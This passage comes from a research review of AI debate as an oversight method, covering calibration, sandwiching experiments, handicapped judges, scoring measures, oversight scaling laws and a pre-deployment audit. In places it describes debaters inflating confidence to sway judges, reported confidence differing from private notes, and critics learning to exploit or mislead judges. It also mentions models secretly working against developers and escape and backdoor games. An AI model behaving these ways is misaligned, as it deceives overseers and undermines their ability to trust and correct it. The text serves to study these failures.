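Gleave and Irving (2022) encountered this distinction in *Uncertainty Estimation for Language Reward Models*, when they tried to make better use of human raters. Reward models predict human ratings, and they wanted to find the comparisons that would teach such a model the most. They estimated that one person would need more than four years to make 100,000 comparisons at five minutes each.

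Uncertainty that more ratings would remove had to be separated from uncertainty that would remain. Asking another person helps if the model lacks a fact, but it helps less if people disagree about which of two summaries is better.

Gleave and Irving trained several copies of a reward model, each with a different random final layer and a different sample of the data, and treated disagreement among the copies as a sign of missing knowledge. On summaries of Reddit posts, the copies' combined predictions were well calibrated. But choosing training comparisons by disagreement improved the model no more than choosing them at random. In a test where the researchers knew the true probabilities, the correlation between disagreement and error was at most 0.36.

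They suspected that the copies were too similar because they all came from one pretrained model. If so, agreement between copies of a debater is also weak evidence that the copies are right.

These reward models were tiny by current standards, with at most 1.3 billion parameters. *RewardUQ* (2026) compared common methods of estimating reward models' uncertainty and found that a model's size and starting point mattered most, and that most earlier work could have benefited from different design choices. The 2022 result may therefore be a poor guide to what is possible now.

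### Evidence from forecasting

Forecasting contests provide some of the best recent evidence about models' confidence, because nobody knows the answers when the forecasts are made and the scoring penalizes misplaced certainty. *FutureEval Summer 2026 Results* (Wilson, 2026) compared a team of the ten best AI forecasters with ten professionals at Metaculus, a forecasting platform. The AI team trailed by 20 points per question in the second quarter of 2025. By summer 2026 the gap was only 0.26 points, which could easily be due to chance, although the four best individual forecasters were still people.

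In July 2026, the Forecasting Research Institute's *AI models have likely reached parity with superforecasters on ForecastBench* reported a similar result against people with exceptional forecasting records. In November, Alexander (2026) judged in *The AI Forecasting Agenda* that AI forecasters equal or beat the best human forecasters on traditional questions.

Contest scores depend on knowledge as well as calibration, and part of the calibration comes from outside the model. According to Metaculus' *FutureEval*, most winning systems combine several forecasts, adjust the resulting probabilities and cap extreme ones. A debate could use the same techniques, but developers need questions with known outcomes to learn how to adjust the probabilities. An adjustment learned from election forecasts may not work for claims about whether a proof is sound.

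Alexander also lists conditional questions, such as how one party's victory would change the chance of a stock market crash, among the remaining challenges. Debate depends on questions like this. In prover-estimator debate, the estimator has to assign a probability to each subclaim, and also to a conclusion given that certain subclaims are true.

### When confidence helps to win

Forecasters scored with the Brier score do best by reporting the probability they believe. The penalty is the squared difference between the stated probability and the outcome, which counts as 1 if the event happens and 0 if it does not. If a forecaster is right to be 70% sure, the expected penalty is 0.21 for saying 70% and 0.27 for saying 95%. A debater rewarded according to a judge's verdict faces no such penalty, so it does better by saying 95% if sounding sure impresses the judge.

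Expressing confidence may well make a model more persuasive. In *CRAwDAD*, models were more likely to give up an answer when their partner expressed more confidence, though the more confident arguments may also have been better. Neither model ever reported confidence below 60%. In Prasad and Nguyen's debates, models grew more overconfident as they argued, and the confidence they reported sometimes differed from what they wrote in their private notes.

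Nobody appears to have measured whether calibration survives training to win debates. Those two studies used models without such training, and the forecasting systems competed on accuracy rather than for a judge's vote. Rewarding a debater for winning would probably make its public statements of confidence less reliable, but it might not affect the model's private estimates, because a model can learn to exaggerate its confidence without changing those estimates. In Kenton and colleagues' experiments, a critic rewarded for classifying solutions correctly learned to do so reasonably well, while critics rewarded for winning mostly stopped conceding.

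One remedy is to ask the debater for probabilities outside the debate and reward it separately for their accuracy, using questions whose answers developers can eventually check. This would give the debater an incentive to estimate its chances accurately, even if it had none to disclose them to the judge. It might still learn to report its estimates honestly only on the kinds of question that developers can check.

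The judge's confidence also matters, because overseers could send uncertain verdicts to a more careful reviewer. *AI Debate Aids Assessment of Controversial Claims* reports that debate improved people's Brier scores on claims about COVID-19 from 0.272 to 0.231, while advice from a single model (consultancy) worsened them from 0.266 to 0.335. Always answering 50% would score 0.25, so the judges started slightly worse than this baseline and ended slightly better after debate but much worse after consultancy.

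Sending only uncertain verdicts to a reviewer would miss some mistakes. When a critic shares the proposer's blind spot and the judge has no reason to doubt them, all three can be confident and wrong. To find these errors, overseers would also have to review a random sample of confident verdicts.

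## How could one measure whether models are ready for debate?

Debate is meant for questions whose answers nobody can check, but experimenters need to know the right answer to tell whether a debate reached it. They therefore use questions with known answers and hide those answers from the judge. A good result is stronger evidence when the test closely resembles real use, where the question is beyond the judge's ability and there is no known answer to check against.

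### Sandwiching

Many of these tests follow a design that Ajeya Cotra proposed in *The case for aligning narrowly superhuman models* (2021). Experimenters choose a task at which a model is better than one group of people and worse than another, so that its ability is sandwiched between theirs. The less able group supervises the model, using debate or some other method, and tries to match the judgments of the more able group. Cotra's example was medical advice from GPT-3, OpenAI's 2020 language model, which was trained on a lot of medical text but by default wrote like a random internet user. People without medical training would try to get good advice out of it, and doctors would judge how well they did.

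Bowman, Hyun and colleagues (2022) describe the procedure in more detail in *Measuring Progress on Scalable Oversight for Large Language Models*. The non-experts may try anything except asking experts or reading what experts have written. They keep adjusting their approach until they are confident in the model's answers, and the experts score the result only after that. If the result scores too low, the researchers revise the method and start again. The goal is a method that works on the first attempt without the experts' score, because nobody could provide one for a model that surpassed every expert.

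Their own experiment tested something simpler than debate. Participants chatted with a language model and then answered multiple-choice questions. One group had practice exam questions from MMLU, a test covering many academic and professional subjects. The other had five minutes to answer a question about a story that takes 15 to 30 minutes to read.

| | Exam questions | Story questions |
|---|---|---|
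| People alone | 57% | 49% |
| Model alone, best method | 66% | 67% |
| People with the model | 75% | 77% |
| Combined vote of four people with the model | 78% | 86% |
| Experts (published estimates) | 90% | 94% |

Individuals working with the model closed 55% of the gap between their unaided score and the experts' score on exam questions, and 63% on story questions. *Steering LLMs via Scalable Interactive Oversight* (2026) uses a similar measure for a different problem. A non-expert directs a model toward a result they cannot fully specify, and an expert who took no part in the work scores how close the model came.

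The 2022 results probably overstate how well the method works. Bowman and colleagues recruited ten people but dropped two who, working alone, did far better than the others and better than the model. Sandwiching needs non-experts who are worse than the model, but removing the best people also makes it harder to notice when the model's help is useless. Participants also saw the right answer after each question, so they could learn which ways of questioning the model worked, which an overseer with no answer key could not do. When the group's combined confidence was at the scale's maximum of 99%, its answers were right on 81% of exam questions and 88% of story questions. This overconfidence is a serious failure in a sandwiching test because the non-experts have to decide for themselves when their method is good enough.

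Bowman and colleagues pointed out that debate suits this design well. A debater that has to defend a wrong answer will try to mislead the judge even if the model is usually honest, which makes the test harder and more realistic.

Sandwiching stops working when no expert is better than the model. Cotra suggested that a method that had worked in many fields and for supervisors of many ability levels would probably keep working when models went from slightly worse to slightly better than the best people. Experimenters could test this by developing a method with weaker models and predicting its results with stronger ones before running the experiments. A commenter on Cotra's post doubted that researchers would get that far. The commenter wrote that a business owner who knows no law already has to get a good contract from a lawyer who doesn't know what the owner wants, and that people still have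 no good solution to this after centuries of practice.

### Ways to make the judge weaker

Google DeepMind's *An Approach to Technical AGI Safety and Security* described the core difficulty as simulating the gap between people and a superhuman AI system. Experimenters have handicapped judges in several ways, but none reproduces the whole gap.

Hiding a text from the judge is the easiest method to repeat. Michael (2024) described it in *Empirical Progress on Debate* as an easy form of sandwiching, in which anyone who has read the story counts as an expert and the judge, who hasn't, is the non-expert. But hiding the text doesn't weaken the judge's reasoning, so the judge can follow almost any argument once a debater quotes the right passage. Someone supervising a superhuman system might have every relevant document and still not understand the argument. A time limit has the same weakness, because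 the judge could do the task with more time.

A smaller model used as the judge differs from the debater in many ways at once, including knowledge, reasoning and resistance to persuasion. *Humans Correct Their Judgments Through Debate, but Weaker AI Models Do Not* gives this breadth as a reason to prefer smaller judges. The drawback is that the judge may not be weaker on the test questions. The judges in that study ranked below the debater on general leaderboards, but several already knew most of the answers. Kenton and colleagues checked for this in their 2026 training experiment by having the judge solve the problems itself.

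A small model is also a poor imitation of a person. It can read a long transcript in seconds, but it may lose track of a simple instruction and doesn't have a person's decades of experience of being lied to.

Experimenters can also limit how much a judge reasons, as Kenton and colleagues did to weaken their judges further. This widens the gap between judge and debaters without changing the judge model. But debate depends on the judge being able to think carefully about one small claim, which human overseers can do for an hour even if they don't understand the whole argument. Restricting a judge to a few words prevents this, so it may make debate look worse than it is.

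Some researchers restrict the debaters' reasoning to leave room for improvement on an easy task. Kenton and colleagues object that this weakens the model artificially, and they chose harder problems instead.

Tools may also give debaters an advantage over the judge. Pallavi Sudhir, Kaunismaa and Panickssery (2025), in *A Benchmark for Scalable Oversight Mechanisms*, gave some debaters a calculator but did not give the judge one. This handicap is mild on grade-school mathematics, because the judge can understand every step and the arithmetic is only tedious.

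Non-expert human judges most closely match how debate would be used in practice, but they are slow and expensive. The questions also have to be too hard for them to answer unaided, like those in the graduate-level science test from Bowman's group.

Each handicap leaves something out, so a result that holds under several of them is stronger evidence than a large effect under one. Results can also depend on the size of the handicap. *Collaborative Disagreement Resolution for Scalable Oversight* (2026) compares debate with a cooperative method in which two models work through their disagreement step by step. The cooperative method did 6.3% better than debate on average with the weakest judge, but 3.7% and 2.8% worse with two stronger judges, so an experiment with only one judge could have favored either method.

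### What a test question needs

Useful questions are ones the debaters sometimes get wrong and the judge gets wrong more often. Otherwise, an experiment has little to measure. In 2023, GPT-4 with a search engine correctly answered 39% of the science questions from Bowman's group. By May 2026, Elasky and colleagues listed graduate-level science among the tasks leading models succeed at. They found that most tests available for their own experiment either had unreliable answer keys or were saturated, meaning that models already answered nearly every question correctly.

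These two faults make each other worse. Suppose a proposer answers 97% of 1,000 questions correctly, and the answer key is wrong on 2% of them. The proposer makes only 30 real mistakes, but the key marks about 49 of its answers wrong, including 19 that are right. A critic that correctly supports those 19 answers appears to have missed 19 errors. If the proposer answers only 70% correctly, the same faulty key marks about 308 answers wrong, only 14 of which are right.

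Saturation also leaves even a good critic little room to improve accuracy, because a judge that accepts every answer is already right 97% of the time in this example. Training a critic on such questions can teach it to invent flaws, as may have happened in the July 2026 project on competition mathematics.

Questions can also be too hard. If the debaters are guessing, they have no knowledge to pass on to the judge.

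Debate would be most useful on questions where reliable answers are scarcest. Bowkis and colleagues give the example of judging how relevant an experiment on one AI model is to whether another model is secretly working against its developers. This is one step in a larger safety assessment, yet experts may disagree about it. Breaking a question down still helps if the parts are easier to judge than the whole, but they say nobody knows how far this holds for AI safety research. Experimenters could start to find out without an answer key by measuring whether independent experts agree more often about the leaf claims than about the original question. Agreement would not prove the experts right, but persistent disagreement would show that the debate had not ended in claims a judge could reliably check.

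The debaters also have to disagree on substance. Models trained to be truthful may drift toward the same position and express it in different words. To prevent this, *Humans Correct Their Judgments Through Debate, but Weaker AI Models Do Not* required each debater to keep to a broader position. A debater who said that the United States had only funded exploratory research on supersonic airliners also had to maintain that no such aircraft had ever existed.

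The wrong answers in a test need to be prepared as carefully as the right ones. Pallavi Sudhir and colleagues had Claude 3.5 Sonnet write false solutions to arithmetic problems, then assess and revise them. They told it to avoid answers that a judge could reject without doing the mathematics, such as a negative height, and to remove differences in style that would give the false solution away. The proposer's own mistakes are even better test material, because a critic will have to find those errors in actual use.

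Finally, neither the judge nor the debaters should have seen the question before. A judge that remembers the answer can ignore the debate, so careful researchers record the judge's answer before the debate begins. New questions avoid the problem for a while, but each new set needs a new answer key. The questions that are easiest to score, such as programming problems with automatic tests, are also the easiest for developers to train on, so scores on them tend to approach the maximum first.

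### Judge accuracy and the advantage of honesty

Most debate experiments report how often the judge is right, but this measure can mislead. Pallavi Sudhir and colleagues illustrate the problem with an imaginary method called OpenTrust, in which a model chooses an answer and the judge always believes it. On a sample of grade-school mathematics problems, Claude 3.5 Sonnet chose to argue for the right answer more than 90% of the time, so a judge using OpenTrust would be right just as often. Yet OpenTrust involves no oversight, and it would reward a model equally for lying and for telling the truth.

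They propose measuring how much more reward a model earns by arguing for the true answer than by arguing for the false one. They call this the agent score difference:

ASD = log p(true) − log p(false)

Here p(true) is the probability the judge gives the true answer after a model has argued for it, and p(false) is the same for the false answer. If these are 0.8 and 0.6, the difference between their natural logs is about 0.29. They add up to more than one because they come from two separate conversations. In a debate between identical debaters who speak simultaneously, there is only one conversation, since the judge hears both sides whichever answer a debater is assigned. If the judge gives the true answer a probability of 0.8, the false one gets 0.2, and the difference between the logs is about 1.39.

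Pallavi Sudhir and colleagues tried the measure on 100 grade-school problems with GPT-4o mini as the judge. The version they reported is based on the Brier score and runs from −2 to 2. Debate scored between 1.37 and 1.42, depending on the format, and consultancy scored between 0.28 and 0.37. A judge that heard no arguments scored 1.24, so most of debate's lead over consultancy came from the judge doing badly when it questioned a single consultant. Compared with hearing no arguments, debate raised the judge's average confidence in the right answer from about 81% to about 85%.

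The following invented results show how judge accuracy and the advantage of honesty can lead to different conclusions. The model chooses its own answers, and 90% of them are right.

| | Consultancy | Debate |
|---|---|---|
| Judge accepts a right answer | 95% | 85% |
| Judge accepts a wrong answer | 90% | 25% |
| Judge accuracy when 90% of answers are right | 86.5% | 84% |
| Judge accuracy when 50% of answers are right | 52.5% | 80% |
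| Advantage of a right answer over a wrong one | 5 points | 60 points |

Judge accuracy is 2.5 points higher in consultancy than in debate. But the consultancy judge accepts nearly every answer, so training with it would reward right answers barely more than wrong ones. On harder questions, where the model is right only half the time, the same judge is little better than chance. The debate judge rejects more right answers, but training with it would strongly favor right answers over wrong ones.

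The logarithmic version can also mislead, because it depends on the ratio of the two acceptance rates. A judge that accepts 20% of right answers and 5% of wrong ones rejects most good work, yet its logarithmic difference (1.39) is larger than that of the debate judge in the table (1.22). Both acceptance rates are therefore worth reporting alongside any single score.

Pallavi Sudhir and colleagues acknowledge that the measure, like other experiments that assign sides, also depends on how well a model lies when told to. They suggest looking at the questions on which honesty has the smallest advantage as well as at the average, because the average can be high even if lying works better on a few topics.

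### The quality of the answers

Michael said in 2024 that debate research had shown that a supervisor could become more accurate, but that the aim was to train more accurate models. Experimenters can measure whether debate achieves this only by training models with it, as the Google DeepMind team and the July 2026 project have since done.

Answer quality matters most in use, but measuring it alone can miss a failing judge, as it did in the July project. Training experiments also need to track how well the judge agrees with the known answers, for example using the Matthews correlation coefficient. They need a run without a critic as well, because better answers alone would not show that the critic had helped.

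Holland and colleagues warn of hidden influence that better answers and accurate verdicts would not reveal, so they want evaluations to also examine what transcripts convey.

All of these measures need many questions. Elasky and colleagues used 120 puzzles, and their uncertainty intervals for debate's benefit were 17 to 20 percentage points wide. Detecting rare failures requires far larger tests. If a system makes no errors on n independent questions, an experimenter can be 95% confident only that its error rate is below about 3/n. Showing that the error rate is below 1% therefore takes about 300 questions without an error, and showing that it is below one in 100,000 takes about 300,000.

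### What happens as the gap widens?

A test of today's models provides little information about future ones unless it also shows a trend. In *Scaling Laws For Scalable Oversight*, Engels, Baek and colleagues (2025) looked for a trend in four games between an overseer and an opponent trying to defeat it. In the debate game, the overseer was the judge. Thirteen language models took the roles of judge and debater in different pairings. The debaters argued assigned sides for three rounds, and the judge could not see any source article. The questions came from four datasets, with 20 from each.

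From the results, the researchers gave each model one Elo rating as an overseer and another as an opponent. An overseer with rating G beats an opponent with rating H with probability

1 / (1 + 10^((H − G)/400))

The overseer has a 50% chance of winning if the ratings are equal, and about a 9% chance if its rating is 400 points lower. The researchers then compared these ratings with each model's general ability, as measured by Chatbot Arena, a website where people vote for the better of two chatbot answers. They expected skill at each game to stay flat while models were too weak to play, then rise with general ability, and level off once models played as well as possible.

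On three of the four datasets, more capable models were better judges, while more capable debaters were no harder to judge. On the fourth, ability made little difference in either role. Engels and colleagues found these results promising because they suggest that a good judge could cope with very persuasive debaters. But both debaters improved together in these games, so the results also mean that better debaters did not help the judge, although they did in Khan and colleagues' hidden-text test.

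The researchers also estimated how well oversight would work as a chain, in which a trusted model oversees a somewhat stronger one, which then oversees one that is stronger still. Every link has to hold, so three links that each succeed 80% of the time succeed together only 51% of the time. For a final model rated 400 points above the first overseer in general ability, they estimated these success rates:

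| Game | Estimated success |
|---|---|
| Debate | 51.7% |
| Mafia, a party game of hidden identities | 13.5% |
| Finding a backdoor hidden in a program | 10.0% |
| Containing an AI system in a simulated escape | 9.4% |

Debate closed only about 3% of the gap between guessing and perfect judgment. Elasky and colleagues cite it as having the highest success rate of the games, but a judge who flips a coin is right half the time, as Engels and colleagues note, whereas a random player almost never wins the other games.

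The estimate also extrapolates well beyond the data. The most and least capable models in the study were 274 points apart, so no pairing came near a gap of 400. The calculation assumes that the fitted lines continue and that skill does not level off. The method is still useful for testing readiness if experimenters use harder questions, subtract the score expected from guessing, and include the widest gaps they can find.

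### An audit before use

A developer who wants to use debate for a particular kind of work needs a narrower test. Elasky and colleagues propose asking beforehand whether the critic is better than the judge at telling right answers from wrong ones, and whether the judge will check what the critic says. These two conditions separated success from failure in their five pairs of models.

A developer could collect proposed answers with known labels from the intended field, and have the judge and the critic classify each one separately. If the critic's macro-F1 is no higher than the judge's, the critic can add little to the judge's own classifications. The developer would then run debates and read a sample of transcripts to see whether the judge worked anything out for itself. These transcripts need to include the critic, because two of the judges in Elasky and colleagues' experiment checked less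 when a critic took part.

The audit covers only five pairs, and Elasky and colleagues caution that it does not apply directly to debates with assigned sides. Training would also make the first question harder to answer. Once a critic has learned to attack every solution, its arguments no longer show which ones it believes are wrong, so the developer would have to ask it outside the debate. Training also changes both debaters, so an audit of the original models would soon be out of date.

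Where no labels exist, the audit can only use the nearest field that has them. The developer then has to argue that the results carry over, and passing by a wide margin in several neighboring fields would support that argument better than passing narrowly in one.

The table below applies these ideas to each ability that debate requires. Published work mostly shows which direction a result should go and gives few numbers, so most of the numerical thresholds are illustrative. A developer should set thresholds according to how much harm an error could do.

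| Ability | Test | Failure it would catch | What would count as enough |
|---|---|---|---|
| Arguing for the truth | Have the same model argue for true and false answers before the judge | Falsehoods earn as much as the truth | **Source:** look at the worst cases as well as the average (Pallavi Sudhir and colleagues). **Illustrative:** right answers lead by 30 points on every topic |
| Finding flaws | Mix a proposer's natural mistakes with sound arguments | The critic objects to everything or blames the wrong step | **Source:** the critic classifies answers better than the judge does (Elasky and colleagues). **Illustrative:** it locates 90% of flaws and objects to under 5% of sound arguments |
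| Defeating obfuscated arguments | Use long arguments for claims that a separate method shows to be false | The critic knows that the claim is false but cannot find the error | **Illustrative:** the honest side wins 90% of these debates |
| Citing evidence | Compare each claim with its quotation and look for omitted evidence | An accurate quotation supports only part of the claim | **Illustrative:** 95% of claims have full support after the opponent's challenge |
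| Knowing when it may be wrong | Ask for probabilities outside the debate, on questions that can later be settled | The model is confident when it is wrong | **Illustrative:** claims given a 90% chance turn out true 85% to 95% of the time |
| Judging, for a model | Read transcripts of debates with a critic present | The judge repeats what a debater said | **Source:** the judge treats objections as claims to check (Elasky and colleagues). **Illustrative:** it does so in 90% of verdicts |
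| Judging, for a person | Ask for an answer before and after the debate | The debate adds nothing, or talks people out of right answers | **Source:** over 90% right after at most ten minutes (OpenAI's 2019 target) |
| Withstanding training | Train on the judge's verdicts and keep the known answers for scoring | The debaters learn to exploit the judge | **Source:** the judge's agreement with the known answers does not fall (Kenton and colleagues). **Illustrative:** answer accuracy stays within one point of its peak |
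| Coping with a wider gap | Vary the strength of judges and debaters separately | Debate works only between near equals | **Source:** overseers gain more from added ability than their opponents do (Engels and colleagues). **Illustrative:** the advantage of honesty does not shrink when the gap doubles |
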